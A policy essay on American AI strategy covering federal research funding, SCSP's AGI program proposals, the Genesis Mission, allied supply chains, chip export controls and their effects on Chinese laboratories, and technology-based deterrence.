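In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI proposed that Congress double AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. SCSP repeated the proposal in 2024 with the same deadline. The target was already unrealistic by then, because two doublings from $3.3 billion would have produced only about $13 billion. Funding would pass $32 billion in fiscal 2030 if Congress began doubling it in fiscal 2027.

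The shortage also affects researchers who rely on a smaller program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives scientists and students access to computing power, data and software. A task force set up by Congress recommended $2.6 billion for it over six years, or more than $400 million a year, but the Atlantic Council commission puts its actual funding at about $30 million a year. Academics who have access to AI chips typically have one to eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

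### The AGI memo

SCSP's plans for AGI became much more ambitious within eight months. The Vision had asked for a task force to study the path to AGI, prepare workers and schools, propose rules and coordinate with allies. In January 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* asked for several programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

A steering committee of scientists and technologists would start the programs within six months and report directly to the president. SCSP modeled the committee on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which promoted early work on radar and the atomic bomb. A small group of technology strategists would work full-time under the vice president on related fields such as energy and data centers.

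The most concrete proposal was a government AGI cluster, a large installation of AI computers on a military base near Washington. A general would run it under the president's AI adviser, much as a general had helped run Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop Covid-19 vaccines. SCSP expected military engineers and quick permits to speed up construction, and it wanted government agencies to have ready access to the cluster. It also asked for options to attack and defend AGI systems.

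SCSP wanted full federal funding for these programs, followed by a national infrastructure bank. The bank would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for large AGI projects, so that private investors would carry more of the cost.

SCSP argued that the United States could afford several moonshots at once because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". Different teams could try different methods, so the country would not depend on any one of them working. This is a sensible way to handle scientific uncertainty, but the memo includes no cost estimate. Several government programs training frontier models would compete with one another, and with American companies, for the same chips.

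Two months earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first recommendation of its annual report. It wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI-related supplies top priority in procurement. The commission proposed one program and SCSP proposed several, but they differed more on who would own the machines. Under the commission's plan, the government would mainly pay companies, while SCSP wanted at least one large system under military management.

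### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its own strategy, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work on the plan, drew on more than 10,000 public comments and is responsible for carrying it out. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

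In *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari welcomed the plan and pointed out where it matched SCSP's advice. The plan called for faster permits for data centers and power plants, data centers on federal land, more government use of AI, and support for robotics and advanced manufacturing. He also repeated SCSP's view that the ultimate goal of such a plan should be AGI.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of August 27, 2026. It judged that the administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54 and begun work on 9, but could not verify progress on the other 33. Most of the evidence was documents, such as guidance, requests for information and funding announcements. The Wilson Center found no completed data centers or new power supplies that it could attribute to the plan, which it blamed mainly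 on how hard it has become to build infrastructure in the United States.

The government has offered federal land for data centers, which preserves part of SCSP's idea for an AGI cluster. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round. For Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, officials selected a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power generation. This arrangement could be as fast as SCSP wanted, but a private company would develop the site.

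Private investors have also taken on some of the work SCSP intended for an infrastructure bank. In August 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on new ways to finance AI computing. If these agreements are finalized, a federal bank would be harder to justify for ordinary data centers, but it might still help with projects that private lenders consider too risky or too slow to pay off, such as new kinds of power plants.

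SCSP had also wanted new bodies in Washington to direct such efforts. One was the Technology Competitiveness Council, which the National Security Commission on AI had already proposed. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, presented to a Senate forum, recommended that the vice president chair it. Another, the Office of Global Competition Analysis, would compare the United States with its rivals and warn about important technologies. SCSP asked Trump to establish the council within his first 100 days, but the administration gave the coordination of its AI plan to the existing Office of Science and Technology Policy. That saved time, but the Wilson Center's audit suggests that much of the unfinished work depends on money from Congress, companies and foreign governments as well as coordination.

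### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the closest thing to the kind of national program SCSP wanted. It is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, and it combines the Department of Energy's data, supercomputers and laboratories with the work of universities and private companies. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for initial projects, including a shared computing platform, AI models for science and robotic laboratories that can run experiments on their own.

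The program grew considerably the following summer. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports commitments from more than 15 agencies and the selection of 278 projects. FedScoop had reported a funding call of about $293 million with winners due that month. If the 278 projects are the winners of that call, they would be small, averaging about $1 million each.

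The $5 billion cannot simply be added to the $3.3 billion for civilian AI research. The White House includes research facilities and datasets among the agencies' contributions, and some of the work is military, such as designing parts for nuclear weapons.

The White House listed at least 18 challenges, including finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, developing better chips and building a quantum computer reliable enough for scientific use. Some of these goals resemble SCSP's moonshots. For example, a project to detect biological threats early would accomplish part of what Medshield is meant to do. But the mission applies AI to science in general, and building AGI is not one of its goals.

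SCSP wanted each moonshot to have a National Mission Manager accountable for its success. Genesis has a director, but one person would find it hard to answer for 18 challenges spread across agencies with their own priorities and budgets. The overall target also varies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy says in one place that Genesis should double the productivity of research "by the end of the decade" and in another that it should do so within a decade. In a later announcement, the White House referred to doubling research output, which the country could also achieve by spending twice as much. Apollo's target of landing astronauts on the moon before 1970 was clearer because anyone could tell whether it had been met.

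### What a program adds when companies spend more

Private spending on AI is so large that a federal program may seem pointless. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares the government's $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. Even SCSP's $32 billion would be less than a third of the private total. AI companies also employ many of the leading researchers, and Segal thinks these companies understand the technology better than the officials who would regulate it.

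A program can still be useful if it pays for work that companies neglect. The Atlantic Council commission points out that deep learning and reinforcement learning, two of the techniques behind today's models, came from university laboratories with federal funding. It wants more public money for research with no immediate commercial return, including work on securing AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers. By this reasoning, the case for NAIRR is stronger than the case for a government AGI cluster, because companies already have a strong incentive to build more capable models but little reason to supply thousands of university researchers with chips.

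The government also has powers that companies lack, such as opening federal land, issuing permits and admitting foreign scientists. It can promise to buy a product before anyone has built it, which SCSP recommends to reduce the risk for private investors. A battery maker in A123's position would probably have gained more from a guaranteed customer than from another research grant.

All of this requires companies and the government to be willing to work together. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading AI company, over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that companies and the state have not yet found a stable balance, and he warns that government overreach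 could slow innovation and make foreign partners distrust American technology.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, proposed a "grand bargain" between the government and AI companies. Broadly, the government would help the companies with energy, talent and security, and the companies would help the government use AI for national security while respecting democratic values. This would cost far less than a state-run AGI program, but it would not settle who decides when a company objects to a particular military use, the issue over which the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed. Building a cluster on a military base would not settle it either, unless the government could also build a leading model without the companies.

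### Whether spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the emphasis on being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that widely useful technologies such as electricity change the balance of power mainly as they spread through an economy. This usually takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. In his account, the United States rose to economic leadership before the First World War by spreading mechanized production across many industries, although Germany led in newer industries such as chemicals.

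The Atlantic Council commission applies similar reasoning to AI and wants adoption to have the same priority as innovation. In the American information sector, 38 percent of businesses use AI, compared with 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation. China's "AI Plus" initiative aims for AI to reach 70 percent of its economy by 2027, though China may define AI use differently. China also has about five times as many factory robots as the United States.

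Public opinion may slow adoption further. The commission cites surveys in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with at least 79 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and SCSP, 60 percent of Americans somewhat or fully distrusted AI. More research money would do little to change these attitudes. The commission suggests pilot projects in fields such as education, health care and transportation, and clear protections for the people affected.

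SCSP does address adoption. The Vision calls for help for small manufacturers through the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of advisers, and says that the country's main manufacturing programs have about a tenth of the funding of their foreign counterparts. But SCSP's two most prominent spending targets are for research, and a government could meet both without changing how most small factories work.

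If Washington wants economic growth from AI, Ding's argument is persuasive, because a model that few businesses use cannot raise productivity much. For cybersecurity, however, the Atlantic Council commission argues that a lead in developing the most capable models gives the United States and its allies time to strengthen their defenses before an adversary can use similar systems against them. Even a short lead could be valuable, although hospitals and power companies would have to adopt the new defenses before it ended. AGI might also spread faster than electricity did if it could largely adapt itself to each business, but factories would still need to buy and install new machines.

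### Manhattan, Apollo and Warp Speed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one customer, the US government, and one well-defined goal. AI has many customers, including ordinary consumers, who want different things, and experts do not agree on what would count as AGI. The Atlantic Council commission says there is no "narrow Manhattan Project" in the age of AI, because progress depends on energy, skills, data and networks as well as models.

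The commission's members included executives from Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, companies that would gain from public spending on AI adoption and might be hurt by a government-run competitor. The commission's objection to the analogy does not depend on those interests, however, and SCSP partly accepts the objection in its plan, which proposes several AGI programs instead of one.

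Operation Warp Speed is a better comparison. The government supported several vaccines at once, bought doses in advance and left most of the development to companies. Clinical trials showed which vaccines worked. This method would suit a fusion plant or a reliable quantum computer, because engineers could agree on a test beforehand and the government could promise to buy the result. For AGI, officials would first have to replace the general goal with specific tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in the software that runs power grids. A program with such goals might be worth funding even if nobody agreed that it had produced AGI.

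### A national scorecard

SCSP's targets mostly describe what the government should spend or build, and the Wilson Center mainly checked what agencies had done. Neither approach can show whether the United States is becoming more competitive. The Atlantic Council commission therefore proposes a national AI scorecard that would collect regularly updated indicators on public trust, innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and cooperation with allies.

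Much of the information already exists, but different agencies and universities collect it for different purposes. The commission also thinks that analysts pay too much attention to models' test scores and too little to how people use AI at work. Its scorecard would separate early warnings, such as a growing queue of power plants and data centers waiting to connect to the grid, from later results, such as higher productivity, which may take years to appear. SCSP wanted its Office of Global Competition Analysis to do similar work.

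With enough indicators, any administration could find some that were improving and claim success. Congress could make this harder by choosing the most important indicators in advance and setting a level for each that would trigger a change of policy. For example, if AI use in manufacturing stayed near 13 percent, Congress could move money from research to advisers for small factories.

A scorecard cannot show that a government program caused an improvement. Factories, for example, may adopt AI simply because companies have made it cheaper. The Department of Energy could better measure the effect of the Genesis Mission, because it received many more strong proposals than it could fund. It could compare the 278 projects it selected with similar ones it rejected and see after a few years which group had made more progress.

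## Alliances, export markets and technology denied to rivals

Even a well-funded American program would depend on companies abroad. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. It gets the mirrors for them from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from its own subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC in Taiwan uses the machines to make the processors that Nvidia designs in California. None of these companies could take over another's work within a few years, so American strategists count alliances as part of the country's technological strength.

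The proposals give allies three different roles. Under pooling, allies are co-producers that combine their markets, research and factories with American ones. Under adoption, they are customers that run their economies on American chips, cloud services and AI models. Under denial, they help keep the same technology from China. A country may welcome one role and resist another. Japan, for example, might gladly build missiles with the United States, but hesitate to put its tax records on an American cloud and resent losing Chinese orders for its chipmaking tools.

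### What SCSP asks of allies

SCSP argues for pooling resources with allies mainly because of their combined size. China's share of world output in advanced industries, such as aerospace and microelectronics, rose from 3 percent in 1998 to 25 percent in 2020. The United States accounts for about a third of the world's technology spending, but democracies together produce more than 60 percent of world GDP. To use that economic weight, SCSP proposes changing how allies fight, share intelligence, invest and trade.

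In defense, SCSP says interoperable forces are no longer enough and allied forces should be "interchangeable". Interoperable forces can work side by side because their radios connect and one country's tankers can refuel another's jets. With interchangeable forces, a Japanese destroyer could reload with American missiles, or Australian technicians could repair an American drone with parts made in Australia. Allies would have to accept common designs and sometimes give up a national weapon that provides jobs at home. The United States would have to share more secrets. Even Australia and Britain waited about three years after the AUKUS announcement before Washington exempted much of their defense trade from American licensing.

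SCSP also wants allies to collect intelligence together, especially from open sources and on new technologies, and to write shared threat assessments. Writing these assessments would require governments with different interests in China to agree on how dangerous it is. Sharing intelligence would also let Washington put pressure on allies by withholding it, as the Trump administration did in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Kyiv to negotiate.

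SCSP proposes that allies divide up research and investment across their lists of critical technologies, so that each concentrates on what it does best and they avoid paying for the same work several times. But a country that leaves a technology to a partner has to trust that partner to keep supplying it in a shortage. Governments remember cases such as March 2021, when Italy blocked a shipment of Covid-19 vaccine to Australia because Europe was short of doses.

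Moving production to friendly countries, or friendshoring, would be the largest task. According to an estimate SCSP commissioned, the United States and its allies import $1 trillion of strategically critical goods a year from China and countries in its orbit, out of $5 trillion worldwide. SCSP would begin with agreements with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on particular sectors, including network components and critical minerals. Buyers would probably pay more at first, and allied exporters would risk Chinese retaliation.

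In return, SCSP offers allies better access to one another's markets. Its model is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the Cold War forerunner of the World Trade Organization. A "GATT 3.0" would lower barriers among market economies and raise them for governments that break the rules, while still allowing some managed trade with those governments, as the original GATT did with communist Poland and Romania. Allies would find this the most attractive part of the design, but it depends on whether Washington lowers its own barriers. SCSP warned in 2024 that unfocused American protectionism would provoke retaliation from allies.

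### Pax Silica and the supply of minerals

The State Department pursues pooling through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. At its first summit, in December 2025, officials from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia discussed the whole chain, from minerals through chip factories to data centers. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the department added a program in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

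Critical minerals have produced the most agreements so far. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reported that the administration had signed more than 28 by July 2026, and that officials worried the Commerce and State departments had too few people for this kind of commercial diplomacy. The agreements are unlikely to add supply quickly, because new mines and processing plants usually take years to open. China built its dominant position in rare earths over decades, partly by accepting low profits and pollution that other countries did not want.

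Pax Silica also lacks the trade concessions at the center of SCSP's plan. Its founding declaration is a political statement and does not oblige Washington to cut tariffs. A partner that builds a gallium plant to benefit the coalition therefore has no guarantee of favorable terms when selling the gallium in the United States.

### Allies as customers

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that the contest between the US and China will depend on which country innovates and spreads its AI abroad fastest. Its publisher, American Global Strategies, is an advisory firm that draws on former senior US officials. The firm wants an American "stack", from chips and data centers to models and applications, that foreign governments and companies would choose over Chinese alternatives. American suppliers would therefore have to compete on price and quantity as well as performance. The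 firm expects China to have its own exportable stack within a few years and to use it to tie developing countries to Chinese technical standards.

Customers become dependent because switching is expensive. A health ministry that has moved its records to a supplier's cloud, trained its staff on that supplier's tools and hired contractors to build on them is unlikely to switch, even if a rival offers a somewhat better model. The supplier earns the fees and has a strong influence over later standards. SCSP wanted a "Tech Export Accelerator", an office that would find such projects abroad and help American companies bid for them.

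The Trump administration created a similar program, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order in July 2025. Its aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer full packages of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) says that the packages had to exclude Chinese companies and technologies, so a foreign buyer who chooses one also excludes Chinese suppliers, at least for that project.

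The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the department chose the first 33 on November 16, 2026. By then it had renamed the program American SI Exports, for "super intelligence". American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. The chosen companies get faster reviews of their export licenses, priority referrals for federal financing and help in talks between governments.

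Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, object that the program could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce, for example, is on the list but says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so a new foreign contract would not prove that the program had helped. Better evidence would come from countries where a Chinese supplier had been likely to win and the buyer chose an American package after Washington offered financing.

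American suppliers face their hardest competition in open models, which anyone can download and run. The Atlantic Council commission reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, during 2025. The American companies Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have used Chinese models in their products. The commission compares reliance on these models to dependence on foreign telecommunications equipment and thinks it could be hard to reverse. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a user can keep running a downloaded model if relations with China break down, and may be running it on Nvidia chips. However, the user would lose future versions, and a model could contain weaknesses that are hard to find.

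### How chip export controls work

Denying technology to rivals depends mostly on export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a technical threshold and requires companies to get a license to send chips above it to certain places or users. One of the main measures is total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, scores about 15,800.

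BIS also announces how it will judge license applications for each kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to grant one. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application against set conditions. An administration can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

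Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory in the world uses. BIS also restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own controls on the machines their companies make. The United States needs allies most for these machine controls, because it could not easily replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML and would hurt American suppliers if it tried to punish the company.

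### From a ban to licensed sales

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in less than two years. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision that summer and arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into regulation in January.

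According to Baker McKenzie, the January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. These safeguards could keep some chips away from the Chinese military, but they would not stop a commercial laboratory from using licensed chips to build a better model, which the restrictions were mainly meant to prevent.

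The administration also bargained with export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. Six weeks later it suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year as part of a truce with Beijing. In return, as Squire Patton Boggs explains, China promised general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. American factories needed the minerals, but the exchange also showed Beijing that it could get Washington to ease its controls by restricting Chinese exports.

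Lawfare published an explanation for these reversals that does not depend on Trump's temperament. Export controls now deprive American chip companies of billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and the United States relies on those companies for its technological lead. Officials tighten the rules when they worry about China and loosen them when the companies suffer. Chinese buyers lawfully stockpile equipment while the rules are loose. If this is right, a steady, moderate policy might deny China more than a strict one that never lasts.

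### Smuggling and rented computers

Chinese laboratories have also obtained chips without a license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) later complained that BIS was understaffed and underfunded, and that it mostly investigated violations after the fact instead of looking for shell companies and suspicious routes in advance.

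Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized places. A related problem is that BIS has to restrict exports to dozens of countries to stop smuggling into one, which hurts American sellers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes stricter terms for hardware that is easy to divert and looser terms for hardware that is not. This would give sellers a commercial reason to prove where their chips are, if they can.

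Some Chinese companies could obtain chips through subsidiaries abroad instead of smugglers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licenses. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS said that Chinese-owned companies had needed licenses anywhere in the world since 2023. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also reads the 2023 requirement as having stayed in force throughout.

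Renting chips was even simpler, because a laboratory in Beijing can train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data center without any chip entering China. BIS issued a rule against this that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS has to enforce. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang.

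According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centers linked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future purchases.

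Frontier developers train on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The limit is well below that, so it rules out leading-edge training but allows small research projects and ordinary business use. Enforcement will depend on what exporters know. A customer that hides its Chinese parent behind several companies may still evade the limit, and BIS has few people to check.

### What the controls have done to Chinese laboratories

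Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls, so the evidence for their effect is indirect. The effort that laboratories put into evading the controls suggests that the controls matter. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

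China's recent models trail American ones by only a few months despite US export controls. The Atlantic Council commission concludes that the controls have "slowed, but not handicapped" China's efforts, citing smuggling, weak enforcement and Chinese alternatives among the reasons. Its members had opposing interests, since Nvidia and AMD lose sales because of the controls, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

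The November rule could provide better evidence. Some Chinese laboratories rent most of their computing power abroad, while others rely more on Huawei's chips or on Nvidia chips already in China. If releases from the first group slow markedly during 2027 and those from the second do not, the difference will be hard to explain except as an effect of the controls.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

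Critics think denying technology to rivals is self-defeating. According to another article in Lawfare, the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening controls. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. American Global Strategies adds that as China develops substitutes for American technology, controls will hurt China less and the United States more. It suggests that controls on general-purpose AI technology may already have outlived their usefulness.

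A ban on Nvidia's chips plausibly helps Huawei by giving it customers it would otherwise have to compete for. Their purchases fund Huawei's next chip, and their engineers find and fix faults in its software.

OpenRouter's figures do little to support this argument, though. Developers there can choose the cheapest adequate model, and Chinese companies give theirs away. The popularity of Chinese models on the platform reflects good engineering and low prices, but it doesn't show that a chip shortage caused either. The narrowing gap is also ambiguous, because Chinese laboratories trained many of their models on American chips that they had stockpiled, rented or smuggled. It is therefore a poor test of what tighter controls could do.

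Supporters of denial also reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015. When Washington allowed sales again, Chinese officials discouraged them. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Supporters argue that American sales can do little to hold Huawei back if Beijing will reserve customers for it.

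This reply is stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips. Selling China finished chips takes business from Huawei, but selling it lithography machines would help Huawei's manufacturers produce more, so the objection about self-reliance hardly applies to the machines. China is developing its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced type ASML makes, and that the government aims to make working chips on it by 2028. Even so, denying China the machines for a few more years would probably accomplish more than denying it other technology, though the United States cannot do so without the Netherlands and Japan.

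WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a repost of an expert comment, argues that controls alone will largely fail to hold China back. Most supporters could accept that, since they value the controls for the time they provide. The value of that time depends on what the United States does with it and on how soon AI becomes powerful enough for a short delay to matter.

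### Amodei's entente

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined pooling, adoption and denial in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use its lead to gain military superiority.

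The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the program through which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer the same bargain to competing with a stronger opponent.

The proposal fills a gap in SCSP's plan by explaining why a country outside the alliance might cooperate. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may care much more about medicines and economic growth than about Taiwan. But it would have to believe that the coalition will keep sharing after winning, when the coalition no longer needs its support. The analogy with nuclear power leaves some doubt about both this and safety, because India used a Canadian reactor, supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium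 for its first nuclear test in 1974.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called the strategy a delusion soon after Amodei published it. He argued that nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so the AI would win the race. He preferred specialized tools that stay under human control. Amodei's answer, in outline, is that powerful AI is coming whether or not democracies lead, and that a lead would give them room to be careful. This strategy works only if the coalition slows down when it is ahead, which commercial rivals within it would find hard to arrange.

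Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the strategy, because its AI models compete with cheap alternatives from Chinese laboratories. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since China is a market for its chips. The two companies' leaders disagree about chip sales to China, and each takes the position that suits their company's business.

### Selling widely and controlling tightly

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups that would sell American AI abroad. The same day, it filed the remote-access rule, which also requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on. These countries are large or growing markets for data centers, and Singapore had taken part in the first Pax Silica summit.

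An exception in the rule partly reconciles the two policies. Sellers do not need the new license for transactions with qualifying American-owned companies in those countries, provided they report them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center near Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian company can. This makes smuggling less likely and keeps the revenue with American companies. It also leaves Malaysia hosting a business it might have hoped to own, which gives it a good reason to consider buying from Huawei.

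Pooling conflicts with denial when allies are harmed by restrictions that Washington later trades away. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes basic chips for cars, was due to come under the affiliates rule in September 2025. American officials had told the Dutch government that the company would almost certainly need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, saying that it wanted to protect European technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers on several continents ran short of parts. Washington had already suspended the affiliates rule when the Dutch government suspended its order that November.

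The sale of H200 chips to China puts the same strain on the Dutch and the Japanese. The US government wants them to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China while it takes a share of Nvidia's sales there, so they can reasonably ask whether they are protecting the alliance's security or Nvidia's market.

Tariffs have made pooling even harder. In 2025 the administration settled on 15 percent tariffs on most goods from Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and secured investment pledges of $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea. The money may build useful factories, but the deals move allied capital to the United States under pressure, whereas SCSP wanted agreements that would open markets in both directions. That September, immigration officers in Georgia detained more than 300 South Koreans who were helping to build a battery factory. In January 2026, Trump threatened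 new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based. He withdrew the threat within days.

### How allies have responded

Few allied governments have rejected American technology, because they have little to replace it with. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and that its AI companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Europe also has much higher electricity costs than the United States and little of the top research talent. They warn that, on its present course, the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

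Europeans have therefore started by replacing what they can. The International Criminal Court in The Hague decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative, after the United States sanctioned court officials. France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service by 2027. These changes cost little and protect governments against a sudden loss of service, but they do not replace chips or frontier models. ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral, the leading French AI company, in September 2025 was more ambitious because it tied Europe's strongest position in the supply chain to one of its weaker ones.

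The risk of losing access became more concrete in 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models and restored it 18 days later. A legal analysis in Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented. A company could tolerate an 18-day wait for a better writing assistant, but not a hospital or power grid that depends on a model for daily work. The episode gave foreign buyers a reason to keep a second supplier, and a downloaded Chinese model is one of the cheapest options.

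According to Just Security, India is trying not to rely too heavily on American technology because the United States has moved away from an export system with stable rules. This is a setback for the adoption strategy in particular, because India has a huge market, many software engineers and its own quarrels with China, and should be easier to win over than most countries outside the alliance system.

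South Korea has tried to buy the part of the AI stack it cannot make while developing the part it can. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips, while the government was paying Korean teams to build a national AI model. The Atlantic Council commission's proposal for an "allied AI stack", with common standards and shared institutions, would accommodate such arrangements. The Commerce Department may do so as well. Since November 30, 2026, American companies have been able to seek its support for individual deals abroad without selling the whole package.

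## Deterrence through technology and during a race to AGI

SCSP's proposals conflate two claims about deterrence. The first is that a country with better AI and weapons can deter ordinary aggression, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The second is that a race to AGI can stay peaceful, even when one country seems about to win it. These claims can conflict, because a larger American lead makes an invasion look less promising but also gives a rival that fears the lead a reason to attack the laboratories and data centers that produce it.

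### How a lead is supposed to deter

SCSP calls investment in critical technologies "a deterrence strategy unto itself". This is mainly deterrence by denial. SCSP reasons that if the United States reaches the next kind of warfare first, the weapons an adversary has spent years buying will lose much of their value, and its plan for using them will no longer work.

The evidence comes from the two Cold War "offsets", in which the United States used technology to make up for larger Soviet armies in Europe. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons, which threatened punishment as well as defeat. By the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal had caught up, and the Pentagon looked for a conventional answer. Soviet war plans depended on successive waves of tanks, with the later waves waiting far behind the front. A research program called Assault Breaker combined an airborne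 radar that could find these later waves with missiles that would scatter guided munitions over them. Without the later waves, the Soviet plan would fail even if the first wave broke through.

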